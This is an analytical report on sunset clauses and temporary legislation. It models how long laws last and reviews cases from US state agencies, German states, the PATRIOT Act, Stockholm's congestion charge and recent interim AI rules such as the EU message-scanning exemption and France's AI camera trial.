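
A permanent law has no fixed term, but the legislature may repeal it at any time. If the chance of repeal is h each year, the law lasts 1/h years on average.

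A five-year law that the legislature renews 80% of the time has an expected life of 5/0.2, or 25 years. A permanent law with a 4% chance of repeal each year also lasts 25 years on average (1/0.04), so the five-year deadline makes no difference to the average in this example.

An expiry clause shortens a law's expected life only if T/(1 − r) is less than 1/h, which means r < 1 − hT. In the example, 1 − 0.04 × 5 is 0.8, so the two laws have the same expected life if the legislature renews the five-year law 80% of the time. At a renewal rate of 90%, the five-year law would last 50 years on average, twice as long as the permanent one. At 60%, it would last 12.5 years.

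The table gives the renewal rate below which the clause shortens a law's life, for various terms and risks of repeal.

| Yearly chance of repeal if the law were permanent | 2-year term | 5-year term | 10-year term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 98% | 95% | 90% |
| 4% | 92% | 80% | 60% |
| 10% | 80% | 50% | 0% |

Even a 90% renewal rate gives a two-year law a shorter life than a permanent law in the first two rows of the table, and a five-year law a shorter life in the first row only. The bottom right cell is zero because a ten-year law that is never renewed lasts as long, on average, as a permanent law with a 10% yearly chance of repeal.

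Individual laws can last much longer or shorter than the average. Of five-year laws with an 80% renewal rate, one in five ends after its first term, and 41% are still in force after 20 years.

### Where the model breaks down

The model assumes that nobody repeals a temporary law before its term ends. Gersen's account makes this plausible for short terms, and he finds early repeals fairly rare. One exception is the first federal bankruptcy act, which Congress passed in 1800 for five years and repealed after three because many people thought it favoured merchants over farmers. If a five-year law faced the same 4% yearly risk of repeal as a permanent one, as well as an 80% chance of renewal, its expected life would fall from 25 years to about 13. An expiry clause would then shorten a law's life at any renewal rate below 100%. So the clause can prolong a law only if it leads opponents to wait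 for the expiry date instead of seeking repeal sooner. Opponents of a ten-year law have less reason to wait, so the last column of the table is the least reliable.

The model also assumes that the renewal rate stays the same from one term to the next. The rate may rise, because reliance on a law grows over time. Suppose a five-year law has a 50% chance of its first renewal and a 90% chance of each later one. Once renewed, it would last another 50 years on average, so its expected life at the start is 5 years plus half of 50, or 30 years. With a 50% chance at every renewal, it would be 10 years. If the rate does rise, opponents of a rule have their best chance of ending it at the first expiry date, and counts made up mostly of old, often-renewed laws overstate the chance that a new law will be renewed the first time.

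Renewal decisions are linked, so a renewal rate from one decade may be a poor guide to the next. A deadlocked legislature can let many laws lapse in the same month. If renewal depends on the permanent policy that applies when a law lapses, as in the model in *The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation*, a change of majority can affect a whole field of law at once.

Legislatures also often change laws when they renew them. If Congress renews a surveillance power but removes its most controversial use, the model counts the power as having survived, even though the critics may have won most of what they wanted.

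The most serious problem with the comparison is its assumption that the same law could have passed in either form. Many temporary laws pass only because they are temporary. If such a law is renewed for 25 years, the expiry clause has lengthened its life, because without the clause it would not have passed at all.

### American agencies and rules

The largest experiment with expiry dates began in the American states, where the first sunset law passed in 1976. Gersen reports that half the states eventually passed one. The campaign for these laws, led partly by the citizens' group Common Cause, aimed to get rid of agencies and regulations that had outlived their purpose. Under the usual procedure, according to the Mercatus Center (2015), a market-oriented research centre at George Mason University, a law or regulatory board expires after four to twelve years unless the legislature renews it.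 Before then, legislative staff or state auditors review it and recommend ending it, changing it or leaving it alone. Hoffmann and Kullas (2026), in *Mut zum Gesetz auf Zeit* ("The courage to pass temporary laws"), a study for a German foundation that represents family businesses, report that some states dropped their sunset clauses in 1990. Gersen attributes the disappointment with sunset laws to the cost of the reviews for agencies and legislative committees, and to doubts about the benefits. He cites the judge and scholar Guido Calabresi, who thought that only trivial regulations had disappeared, and that legislators would probably have repealed those anyway.

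Texas has had a sunset system since 1977 and reviews about 130 agencies on a twelve-year cycle. The legislature has abolished about forty agencies outright and moved the work of some fifty more into other bodies. If the four rounds so far amounted to roughly 500 reviews, fewer than one in ten ended in outright abolition. With a 90% renewal rate and a twelve-year term, an agency would last 120 years on average. If mergers also count as endings, the rate is nearer 80% and the average life about 60 years.

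Expiry dates can have an effect even when renewal rates are high, because an agency may drop its least defensible rules before a review and then survive it. The study by Jones and Quandt looked for economic effects instead of counting terminations. *New Research*, a summary from the Cicero Institute, the think tank where Quandt works, describes a dataset covering the states year by year from 1963 to 2022. The study separated sunset laws that apply to agencies, those that apply to rules, and those run by the executive, which earlier research had grouped together. Quandt reports the most consistent gains from the laws that apply to agencies, though the size and duration of the gains varied widely between states. Laws that apply to rules helped only where the legislature exercised real oversight and the rules lapsed unless the legislature acted.

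Idaho's legislature used to extend all the state's administrative rules in one yearly bill. In 2019 a dispute kept the bill from passing, and the entire code expired. Hoffmann and Kullas recount how the governor used the gap to have the rules rewritten from scratch. By his count, the code shrank from 8,553 pages to 5,318, though critics reply that page counts do not measure the burden on businesses. For the model, Idaho shows that past renewals can be a misleading guide, since the renewal rate was 100% until every rule expired at once in 2019.

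Review clauses can also produce cuts if someone powerful enforces them. Virginia's agencies had to review their regulations every four years, but many skipped the task or treated it as a formality until the governor set up a central office in 2022 with a target of a 25% reduction. According to his final report, agencies removed or eased 35.7% of their requirements. These cuts did not rely on automatic expiry. In South Korea, where most administrative rules must be reviewed at least every five years, the government's reform committee reports that agencies abolished or relaxed about 20% of the rules they reviewed. Even if they had abolished all of these, the model would give 25 years for a five-year term, and the true figure must be higher because some were only relaxed.

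The American interim final rules described earlier are the extreme case, because they stay in force without anyone deciding to keep them. GAO found that more than half of the major ones had no final version, but this figure measures inaction, so it can't be used as a renewal rate.

### German states that time-limited their laws

In the 2000s several German states went further than the Americans and put expiry dates on ordinary legislation in bulk. Wegrich and colleagues describe a general limit of five years in some states, while Texas allows twelve. Jantz and Veit compared Germany's experience with that of the United States, Australia and Switzerland in *Sunset Legislation and Better Regulation* (2010) and *Sunset Legislation als Instrument der besseren Rechtsetzung* (2011). They judged expiry dates against the ideal that officials and politicians should regularly have to decide whether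 a rule is still necessary.

North Rhine-Westphalia, the most populous state, passed several such acts together in April 2005. The last of them, printed in Land Nordrhein-Westfalen's *Zweites bis Fünftes Gesetz zur Befristung des Landesrechts Nordrhein-Westfalen* (2005), had more than 120 articles. It required the government to give parliament a yearly list of laws with an expiry clause or a reporting duty. Ministries had to put end dates into nearly all new bills and regulations. That duty was itself set to expire at the end of 2011, and the government was supposed to evaluate the system before then and decide whether to continue it. Instead the duty ended. According to a parliamentary question in Landtag Nordrhein-Westfalen's *Abschaffung der Befristung von Normen einschließlich Berichtspflichten* ("Abolition of expiry dates for legal rules, including reporting duties"), the government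 had often delivered the required reports very late and had sometimes extended the deadlines. A later bill in the papers of the Landtag Nordrhein-Westfalen removed the expiry dates from a group of laws on land consolidation, the process of regrouping scattered farm plots. It noted that the people involved would keep saving money through an exemption from fees.

Hesse kept its system, in which guidelines set a standard term of seven years for laws, with ten years for some and exemptions for others. Ten laws were due to expire at the end of 2025. In a bill published by the Hessischer Landtag, the state parliament, the government stated that all ten were still necessary and proposed extending them with slight changes or none, six of them for ten years. According to the Hessischer Landtag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht* (2025), parliament referred the bill to its legal affairs committee on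 24 June, and the committee considered it the same day and recommended passing it unchanged. The Christian Democrats and Social Democrats voted for it, the Alternative for Germany and the liberals voted against, and the Greens abstained. Parliament passed it in September as Land Hessen's *Gesetz zur Verlängerung der Geltungsdauer und Änderung befristeter Rechtsvorschriften* (2025). A 2023 bill from the Hessischer Landtag had proposed the same treatment for seven other laws. Neither extension act had an expiry date.

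Seventeen renewals out of seventeen do not establish a renewal rate of 100%, because a government puts only the laws it wants to keep into a bill of this kind. Any law it allowed to lapse would be missing from the list. The two bills are better evidence of how carefully the state reviews the laws it keeps. A committee that handles ten laws on the day it receives them is not weighing evidence on each. Kysar (2011), a critic of temporary legislation, argues that expiry dates seldom give lawmakers better information or more flexibility, and that their supporters understate the drawbacks. Hesse fits this description, although one of the ten laws merely carries out the federal insolvency code at state level, so a long debate about it would not be expected.

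### Surveillance, insurance and tax breaks

Sixteen sections of the USA PATRIOT Act were due to expire at the end of 2005. After some short extensions, Congress made fourteen of them permanent in March 2006 and gave a new end date to the other two, which covered wiretaps that follow a suspect from phone to phone and court orders for business records. Congress extended these two several more times. In 2013 the former intelligence contractor Edward Snowden revealed that the government was using the business records power to collect the phone records of millions of Americans. Congress banned that practice when it renewed both powers in June 2015, after they had lapsed for about a day. In March 2020 the House and Senate failed to agree on another renewal, and both powers lapsed, except for investigations already under way.

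No section of the act ended for good at its first expiry date, and most became permanent then. But both sections that kept an end date eventually lapsed, and one had already lost its most controversial use. Counting renewal decisions would understate how much the later deadlines helped the act's opponents, because most of those decisions went the supporters' way.

After the attacks of September 2001, insurers stopped covering terrorism or charged a great deal for it. In the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, Congress promised to pay part of any large losses for three years. Gersen thinks the act may have been unnecessary even then, because the market where insurers buy their own cover had largely recovered by the time it passed. By 2019 Congress had renewed the act four times, most recently until the end of 2027, when it will have lasted 25 years. Successive renewals made insurers carry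 more of the risk, but property owners and lenders had come to count on the scheme.

Congress gives many tax breaks short terms and routinely extends them together, so tax lawyers call them "extenders". It created the credit for company research in 1981, extended it more than a dozen times, let it lapse for a year in the mid-1990s, and made it permanent in 2015. Gersen describes a credit for employers who hired disadvantaged workers, which Congress kept extending despite extensive evidence that it had little or no effect on hiring. By contrast, a tax break for legal services that employers provided to their staff expired in 1992, and Congress did not restore it. He concludes that neither automatic renewal nor automatic termination is the norm.

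Tax provisions are a poor guide to other laws, because many have end dates for accounting reasons. A tax cut that ends after a few years costs less on paper, and the Senate's budget rules make it hard to pass a bill by simple majority if it adds to the deficit beyond the budget period. Most of the personal income tax cuts that Congress passed in 2017 were set to end after 2025 for this reason, and in July 2025 Congress made most of them permanent, as their sponsors had always wanted. Gersen also mentions the suspicion that legislators like laws with short terms because each renewal brings the lobbyists back, though he calls his own reasoning about the effects highly speculative.

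### How long laws last without an end date

Using the model also requires the yearly chance that a permanent law is repealed, and the evidence on this is mixed. In 1976 the political scientist Herbert Kaufman published a study of 175 organisations within the American federal government that existed in 1923. Fifty years later 148 of them still existed, which implies a yearly risk of abolition of about 0.3%. At that rate, a five-year expiry clause would shorten an agency's life if its chance of renewal were below about 98%, and even the high renewal rates in Texas are below that.

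David Lewis reached a very different figure in 2002, finding that about 60% of the agencies the federal government had created since 1946 had ended by 1997. Kaufman had started with bodies that already existed in 1923, some of them more than a century old, whereas Lewis included new ones, which often end early. Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell also found that Congress regularly ends or overhauls federal domestic programmes, and is more likely to do so when its membership differs from that of the Congress that created them.

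These counts cover agencies and programmes, and a statute may outlive the office that enforces it. Still, they suggest that the yearly risk is small for old institutions and much larger for young ones. An expiry clause almost certainly shortens the expected life of a long-established agency, but its effect on a new measure is less clear. If a new and unpopular law would face a 10% chance of repeal each year, a five-year clause that leads opponents to wait for the expiry date will prolong the law's expected life whenever the renewal rate exceeds 50%.

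### Stockholm's trial

It is hard to tell whether a temporary law changes people's minds, because pollsters seldom ask the same questions before and after. Underhill and Ayres (2022), in *An Experimental Test of Sunset Clauses*, found no earlier study that had tested in advance whether an expiry clause affects public support for a law. Stockholm's congestion charge is one of the few cases with polling from before and after a trial.

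From 3 January to 31 July 2006, drivers paid to enter or leave the centre of Stockholm on weekdays. The city had also added bus services. Traffic across the charging boundary fell by about a fifth, and queues shortened visibly. The share of city residents who told pollsters they would vote for the charge rose from just over a third in the autumn before the trial to about half by the spring of 2006. The charge stopped on schedule, and traffic increased again. On 17 September the city held a referendum in which about 53% voted to bring the charge back, excluding blank votes. Most of the suburban municipalities that held their own votes rejected it. A new national government, elected on the same day, reintroduced the charge in August 2007 and directed the revenue to roads. Support in the city kept rising, to about two-thirds by the end of 2007 and around 70% by 2011.

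The design was unusually good for learning. Voters had lived without the charge, with it, and without it again, and because it expired by default, only a new decision could bring it back. Edinburgh's voters rejected a similar plan in 2005 by about three to one. The comparison suggests that the trial may have affected the vote, but the two cities differ in many ways and Edinburgh never tested its plan.

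The polls do not show why people changed their minds. Some had probably expected chaos and found shorter queues. The further rise in support after 2007, when the charge was permanent, could equally reflect people getting used to something they could no longer prevent. Other cities may also respond differently. Gothenburg introduced a charge in January 2013 without a trial, and 57% voted against it in a referendum the next year, after 20 months' experience. The politicians kept it anyway.

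### Using the figures for AI

Barbering changes little over a licensing agency's twelve-year cycle. A five-year AI law, however, would cover several generations of AI models, and its definitions might stop fitting the most capable systems before its first renewal. The renewal model measures only how long a law stays in force. A legislature could renew a testing requirement for decades even though its wording no longer covered the systems it was meant to catch.

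The speed of change in AI also affects the chance of renewal, though it isn't obvious in which direction. New measures are more likely to end early than old ones, which supports the view that an expiry clause could prolong AI rules by giving opponents a date to wait for. But pressure for renewal takes time to build. Firms that expect an AI rule to be out of date in three years have less reason to invest in complying with it, so they will have less to lose if it lapses. On that reasoning, an AI law is more likely to lapse at its first renewal than the averages for older laws suggest.

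The forces that drive renewal probably apply to interim AI rules better than the renewal rates do, and the most useful distinction is between laws that benefit an organised group and laws that burden one. Companies lobbied to renew research credits and terrorism insurance, while a powerful lobby opposed the assault weapons ban. A rule that makes AI developers report accidents starts out more like the ban, although large developers might come to favour it if it costs their smaller rivals more. The best comparison would be the first renewals of laws that burden a well-organised industry, but the counts above don't list these separately.

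## Interim laws and regulations on AI

Some of the first binding interim rules on AI have now reached their end dates. Two have enough history to follow in detail. One is an EU exemption that lets messaging services search private messages for child abuse material, and the other is a French experiment that uses AI to analyse surveillance camera images. Lawmakers gave both a short term, failed to renew them in time, and later brought them back.

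### Message scanning in the EU

The EU's ePrivacy Directive of 2002 forbids companies from monitoring people's messages without their consent. It did not originally cover webmail or chat apps, and several of these services voluntarily searched messages for images of child sexual abuse and for grooming, in which an adult wins a child's trust to abuse them. On 21 December 2020 a new definition in EU telecoms law brought these services under the directive, which left the searches without a clear legal basis.

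The Council of the European Union's *Outcome of the European Parliament's second reading* (2026), which contains the latest text of the exemption, describes two ways to search for child sexual abuse material. Services compare images and videos with a database of "hashes", the digital fingerprints of verified abuse material. They can also use classifiers and other AI to analyse text and traffic data. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove such material, argues in *EU Failure on Child Safety* that AI classifiers matter more now because hash matching cannot recognise images newly made with generative AI. According to CADE's *EU extends interim rules for voluntary detection of online child sexual abuse*, the European Commission counts more than 200 times as many reports of newly created abuse material as three years ago and gives the misuse of AI as one cause.

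The EU passed a temporary exemption from the directive in July 2021. It allowed scanning without requiring it, and was to last three years while the EU worked on a permanent law. In May 2022, the Commission proposed a permanent law that would make detection and reporting compulsory. Child protection groups supported the plan. Opponents nicknamed it "Chat Control", and the EU's own data protection authorities warned of a "disproportionate" threat to privacy, according to Arab News' *EU warns urgent to patch legal gap on online child sex abuse* (2026).

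National governments did not agree on a common position until November 2025, and the Czech Republic, the Netherlands and Poland opposed it (Euronews, 2025). The agreed position dropped compulsory scanning and, according to Digital Watch's *EU moves forward on new online child protection rules*, would make the interim arrangement of voluntary scanning permanent.

By then the exemption was about to expire for the second time. After a Commission proposal in November 2023, lawmakers had extended it from August 2024 to 3 April 2026. On 19 December 2025 the Commission asked for two more years. Parliament wanted a shorter and narrower extension, and the amendments it adopted in March 2026 set the end date at 3 August 2027 and limited some of the scanning to cases where someone had reported a specific message, account or interaction (European Parliament, 2026). Parliament and the Council, which represents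 the governments, could not agree. On 26 March 2026 Parliament rejected the extension by 311 votes to 228, according to the European Parliament's *Extension of the temporary derogation from the ePrivacy Directive* (2026), and the exemption expired the following week.

Most members rejected the version on offer, but they did not necessarily want all scanning to end, since Parliament had supported a limited extension only two weeks earlier. Because of the disagreement over terms, the interim rules lapsed under their expiry clause.

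### What happened during the gap

The exemption was out of force from 3 April to 31 July 2026. Officials had predicted serious harm. Agence Europe's *Europol fears a sharp slowdown in investigations into online child sexual abuse* reported that Catherine de Bolle, the head of the EU police agency Europol, expressed grave concern on the day of the vote. The German federal police, the BKA, warned of a drastic fall in reports.

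Google, Microsoft, Meta and Snapchat announced that they would continue scanning, but complained that they had lost legal certainty. The Commission declined to say whether they were breaking privacy rules. Tar (2026) reported in *Platforms face EU legal ‘gray zone’ to continue scanning* that the four companies faced a greater risk of lawsuits. Other companies were more cautious. In August, Tar (2026) reported in *As platforms escape EU legal limbo over CSAM rules, uncertainty still lurks* that firms had spent months taking different approaches to compliance.

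The best figures on the effect of the exemption's end come from Germany. Meister (2026), in *Weiterhin massenhaft Hinweise auf Kindesmissbrauch* ("Still masses of reports of child abuse"), published the answers the interior ministry and the BKA gave in June. The BKA was still receiving more than 10,000 reports a month through the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American organisation that collects companies' reports and passes them to the police. The numbers had fallen slightly, but they often fluctuate, and the BKA could not establish a concrete link with the end of the exemption. Just over half of the reports concerned something criminal under German law.

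Meister, who concludes that the exemption is unnecessary, writes for netzpolitik.org, a news site that has long opposed the scanning plans. The BKA's answer is stronger evidence than his conclusion, because the police had predicted the opposite. Still, the figures cover one country and less than three months, and the BKA also receives reports from hotlines and its own investigations. The figures cannot show how many reports the more cautious companies stopped sending.

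Supporters of the exemption gave a different account. In *Immediate child protection online is essential but EPP continues fighting*, the EPP Group, the largest group in the European Parliament, claimed that platforms were "legally barred" from flagging abuse and that up to 55,000 reports went missing every day. That would be about 20 million reports a year, roughly what NCMEC receives worldwide. The four large companies had also not stopped scanning, so the figure cannot measure what Europe lost. IWF, which campaigned for the exemption, accepts that EU law did not explicitly prohibit detection during the gap, though it left companies unsure what was lawful.

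The warnings did have a precedent. The directive first covered messaging services in December 2020, seven months before the exemption began, and NCMEC's *Driving Advocacy with Data & Insights* puts the fall in reports for EU countries during that gap at about 58%. The 2026 gap had little visible effect, mainly because the companies acted differently. In 2020 Facebook, which then sent most of the world's reports, switched off its scanning of private messages in the EU, while in 2026 its parent company Meta kept scanning.

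The lapse also had the perverse effect of removing safeguards from scanning that continued. Companies that relied on the exemption had to meet conditions such as a human check before reporting newly detected material, a complaints procedure for users, and published yearly reports with error rates. When the exemption lapsed, the largest companies continued to scan on other legal grounds, including their own terms of service, so these conditions no longer applied to them, though general data protection law still did.

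### How the exemption came back

In June the governments moved to revive the exemption, and Parliament's president, Roberta Metsola, supported them. The Council adopted its own text on 2 July and sent it to Parliament for a second reading. In March the proposal had needed more votes for than against. At second reading, the Council's text becomes law unless an absolute majority of all members rejects or amends it, so members who abstained or stayed away helped the proposal. The European Parliament's *Combating child sexual abuse* (2026) gives that majority as 360.

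Parliament voted on 9 July. According to *EU forlænger ordning med scanning af beskeder for overgrebsmateriale* (2026), a report in the Danish newspaper B.T., most of those voting again opposed the extension, but they fell short of the 360 votes needed to block it. In March the exemption would end if the institutions failed to agree, whereas in July it would return unless its opponents gathered enough votes.

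The opponents did win a limit on its scope. Parliament found the necessary majority to exclude messages to which end-to-end encryption "is, has been or will be applied". Only the sender and the recipient can read such messages. Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026) lists WhatsApp and Signal among the exempt services. The French government thought the wording too broad but consented so that reports could resume, according to its statement in a Council of the European Union document (2026). The Council approved the text, which has applied since 31 July, on 23 July.

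The revived exemption ends on 3 April 2028. The preamble ties its length to the time needed to adopt the permanent law and put it into practice, but the operative text gives only the date. Its review clause requires the Commission to report within 18 months on how the exemption is working. The report is therefore due at the end of January 2028, about nine weeks before the exemption expires. The Commission proposed the previous extension fifteen weeks before the deadline, and lawmakers still did not adopt it in time.

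Even supporters of scanning dislike the interim form. Nathalie Meurens of a European child protection coalition told AFP that "temporary measures cannot become the norm" (CP24, *EU renews online child sex abuse detection powers*, 2026). But the revival may have made a permanent law harder to reach. Euronews' *EU countries move to revive temporary message-scanning regime, but it could backfire* (2026) warned in June that it could derail the talks. In late November, Rudl's *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (2026) reported that Parliament insisted on targeted scanning with a judge's permission, the Council and the Commission disagreed, and there was talk of bypassing Parliament's negotiating team. The talks were due to end on 8 December, but on 2 December Reuter's *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (2026) still reported no agreement on important points.

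The governments have less reason to compromise than they had in April. The exemption already gives them most of the voluntary scanning they want until 2028, except on encrypted services. They have also learned that a lapsed exemption can be restored even when most voting members oppose it. Parliament's negotiators, who want the scanning narrowed, gain little from another extension.

### France's experiment with AI cameras

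French transport operators and towns were trying out software that analyses surveillance footage while its legality was still uncertain. In 2022 the data protection authority, the CNIL, concluded that such software changed the nature of surveillance and required a decision by parliament. Parliament then allowed an experiment with the software until 31 March 2025, through the law of 19 May 2023 on the 2024 Paris Olympics.

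The French Senate law committee's *Vidéoprotection algorithmique, sécurité privée* (2025) describes a law that allowed the police, fire services and security staff of the national railway (SNCF) and the Paris transport operator (RATP) to use AI to watch for eight kinds of event at large sporting, recreational and cultural gatherings, including abandoned objects, weapons, crowd surges and fires. The law banned facial recognition and other biometric methods. A prefect, the state's local representative, had to authorise each use for a renewable period of one month. An independent committee was to evaluate the results.

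The experiment ran 47 times, at about 70 places and on some 800 cameras, and cost about €0.9 million. The software was fairly good at detecting people in closed areas, movement in the wrong direction and overcrowding. Its results were uneven for abandoned objects and weapons, and very poor for fires and people who had fallen. There were too few alerts for crowd surges to judge how well it detected them. Alerts led to only eight interventions on the ground, seven by the SNCF and one by the Paris police.

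The senators concluded that these results were too limited to justify either keeping the technology or dropping it. Much of this weakness came from the experiment's design. The interior ministry had ruled out drones and software that learns as it is used. It had picked three suppliers, but the users tested only two of their products. The software ran for 29 days at the Olympics, but most of the other events lasted two or three days. During the Games the streets were so full of police that officers were likely to notice a problem without help from the software. Ranchordás and van Klink had warned of this danger in legal experiments generally.

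All the users wanted to continue, and the evaluation committee found that the experiment had not harmed civil liberties in its design or its operation. The senators recommended an extension with longer deployments away from big events, more choice of software for the users, and a more independent evaluation committee. They also praised the government for running a genuine experiment instead of a first stage towards permanence. A longer trial in a quieter setting would give better evidence, and it would also give the police more time to get used to the software.

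Parliament had already tried to extend the experiment to 2027 by adding a clause to a bill on security in public transport. On 24 April 2025 France's Constitutional Council struck out the clause as a rider because it had not even an indirect link to the bill as first introduced. The judges did not rule on the surveillance itself. The experiment had reached its end date three weeks earlier, so it lapsed. A later law for the 2030 Winter Olympics in the French Alps revived it until 2027.

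Before that date, in the summer of 2026, Parliament passed a security law known as RIPOST, and the Constitutional Council upheld nearly all of it. *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026), by the anti-surveillance group La Quadrature du Net, explains that Article 50 extends the experiment until 2030 and keeps its experimental label. The software may now also be used to monitor the surroundings of buildings and public places that are permanently at high risk of terrorism or serious violence. Permits can last up to three months and can be renewed for as long as the threat persists. A minister will draw up the list of places. La Quadrature du Net did not know whether the evaluation committee would continue.

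The group calls this a strategy of small steps towards permanent surveillance. The new rules can also be read as a response to the senators, who had asked for longer use in clearly defined high-risk areas. Which reading is more accurate depends on whether an independent committee measures the results before 2030 and whether parliament would act on a bad report. Parliament has extended the trial twice since the evaluation, without evidence that the software works well enough to keep. The trial was originally meant to last less than two years and is now due to end seven years after it began.

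### A lapsed ban and a withdrawn chip rule

California banned its police from using facial recognition and other biometric surveillance on body cameras from January 2020, with an expiry date of 1 January 2023. Police organisations had opposed the ban, and the expiry clause worked in their favour. Bills to extend the ban failed, so it lapsed. Bills to bring it back also failed, and the state has had no general ban of this kind since.

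In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the US Commerce Department issued the "Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion" as an interim final rule. It sorted countries into three groups. Close allies could buy advanced AI chips with few restrictions, most other countries faced caps, and countries under an American arms embargo were largely shut out. The deadline for both compliance and public comments was 15 May 2025. On 13 May, the new administration announced that it would rescind the rule, told officials not to enforce it, and promised a replacement.

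The chip rule had no expiry date, so it would have stayed in force by default. But a new government opposed it, and so did major chip makers, including Nvidia. Few companies had rebuilt their business around a rule that did not yet bind them, so the government faced little pressure to keep it. If the change of president had come two years later, more firms and allied governments would have adjusted to the caps, and some might have defended the rule.

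### A pause that became a ban

In January 2020 the school district of Lockport, New York, switched on a facial recognition system to look for people it had barred from its buildings. Parents and civil liberties groups objected. In December 2020 the state passed a law that stopped schools from buying or using biometric identification until 1 July 2022 or until the state's education commissioner authorised it, whichever came later. The law also required a study of the technology.

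The study appeared only in August 2023, more than a year after the date in the law. Because the law said "whichever came later", schools had to keep the systems switched off in the meantime. In September 2023, after the study, the commissioner formally turned the pause on facial recognition in schools into a lasting ban and let districts decide for themselves about other biometric methods, such as fingerprint readers.

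New York's law resembles Article 146 of the Basic Law in that both stay in force until somebody makes a decision. But New York's law named the person who had to decide and required evidence to be gathered for the decision. It also paused a technology that hardly any school had begun to use, so few people had a reason to press for the pause to end early.

### Rules that remain interim

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect on 15 August 2023. The Cyberspace Administration of China and six other agencies issued them for services offered to the public. Providers must use lawful training data, label generated content, and register with the regulator if their service could influence public opinion. By the end of March 2025, 346 services had registered. The agencies added "interim" to the title after the April 2023 draft, but the final version has no end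 date, review clause or named successor.

The government's legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 listed a general AI law, but the 2025 plan did not. Regulators have added detailed rules on labelling, which took effect in September 2025 and build on the Interim Measures. The measures are still in force. Three years is too short to say that they have become permanent, but each new rule that refers to them makes them harder to repeal.

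Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act took effect in May 2024 with a repeal date one year later. It required businesses to tell people in some situations that they were dealing with generative AI, and it set up an office that can relax the rules for companies testing new products. In 2025 the legislature narrowed the disclosure duties and moved the repeal date to 1 July 2027. The one-year term left almost no time to learn from the law, so the first renewal was close to automatic. By the new date, the legislature will have three years of experience with the law.

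### Temporary licences, in force and proposed

Some temporary licences for AI already exist, such as the French prefects' permits for the camera software. Utah's office also makes temporary agreements with companies that want to test a product under lighter rules.

The most important licences now in force concern chips. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), describes a Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Until then, Chinese laboratories could rent time abroad on chips they were not allowed to import. Individual American export licences normally last four years, but the rule requiring them here is another interim final rule, so it has no end date by default. The interim final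 rule of January 2025 was dropped after four months, but the new one already binds the companies concerned.

No American law requires a developer to get approval before it releases an AI model. *The strongest AI bills yet*, from the AI policy publication Transformer (2026), compares proposals for such a requirement. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Both would also create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. Congress had passed neither as of 4 December 2026.

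The expiry of a licence could be harder to enforce for a model than for a camera. When a prefect's permit runs out, the police can switch the software off. A developer can similarly withdraw a model that runs only on its own servers, although its customers would object. But if the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, anyone may have a copy, and those copies could remain in use after the licence ends.

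### Written endings and actual endings

| Rule | Ending as first written | What happened | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU message-scanning exemption, 2021 | Expiry in August 2024 | Renewed to April 2026, lapsed, revived in July 2026 | In force until April 2028 |
| French AI video surveillance, 2023 | Expiry on 31 March 2025, with an evaluation | Lapsed, revived until 2027, renewed early | In force until 2030 |
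| California body-camera ban, 2020 | Expiry on 1 January 2023 | Lapsed | No statewide ban |
| Utah AI Policy Act, 2024 | Repeal on 1 May 2025 | Renewed with narrower duties | In force until July 2027 |
| New York schools pause, 2020 | July 2022 or the commissioner's decision, whichever came later | Hardened for facial recognition in 2023 | Ban on facial recognition |
| China's Interim Measures, 2023 | None | No decision to end or replace them | In force |
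| US chip rule, January 2025 | None | Withdrawn in May 2025 | Not in force |

Of the seven rules, three have been renewed and still have an end date, two have ended without a successor, one has become permanent, and one remains interim with no end date. None has been replaced by a fuller permanent law, although the EU and the Chinese government were both preparing one.

The four rules with expiry dates have faced six such dates between them. Lawmakers moved three of the dates in time: the EU's in 2024, Utah's in 2025 and France's second. The other three passed without a renewal. The EU and France later brought their rules back, but California's ban was not revived. The expiry clause forced a new decision in each case, but a rule's supporters could lose that decision and win a later one.

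Most of the rules that survived permit something. The EU exemption lets companies scan, the French law lets the police use AI, and Utah's act imposes disclosure duties but also offers companies relief from other rules. The two rules that ended placed limits on the police and on chip sellers, who are well organised. This fits the pattern of lobbying over older statutes. New York's pause is an exception because it was a restriction that became permanent. It burdened school districts and a few suppliers, and the restriction stayed in place by default. China's measures also burden developers, but companies there have much less influence over whether a regulation survives.

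The seven cases are binding rules that apply to AI systems or the chips behind them, carry an end date, a pause or an interim label, and have been in force long enough for something to happen. The table omits the chip-licence rule of November 2026 because it is too recent. The selection is not random and favours rules that attracted attention, since a small experimental permit that ended on schedule gets little news coverage. Three of the seven are American state laws, and four concern surveillance or the scanning of private messages, which divide opinion more sharply than most technical rules.

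This set is too small to give a renewal rate for AI rules. If California had renewed its ban, the share of missed dates would have fallen from one half to one third. The set also cannot separate the effect of the clauses from that of politics, since France's experiment lapsed because of a drafting error by parliament and the American chip rule because of an election. All seven rules date from 2020 or later, whereas the Basic Law was forty years old when Germans first had a realistic chance to replace it. The EU and Utah will both have to decide again within eighteen months.

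## Voluntary AI commitments and codes of practice

Governments relied on voluntary company pledges for much of their early policy on advanced AI, and they presented the first pledges as a stopgap until binding rules arrived.

### The White House commitments

On 21 July 2023 the White House announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had accepted eight commitments. The companies would test their models before release, partly with outside experts, and share information about risks with each other and with governments. They would protect unreleased model weights and reward outsiders who reported flaws. They also promised to help users recognise AI-generated sound and images, to publish what their models could and could not do, to research the risks to society, and to develop AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer.

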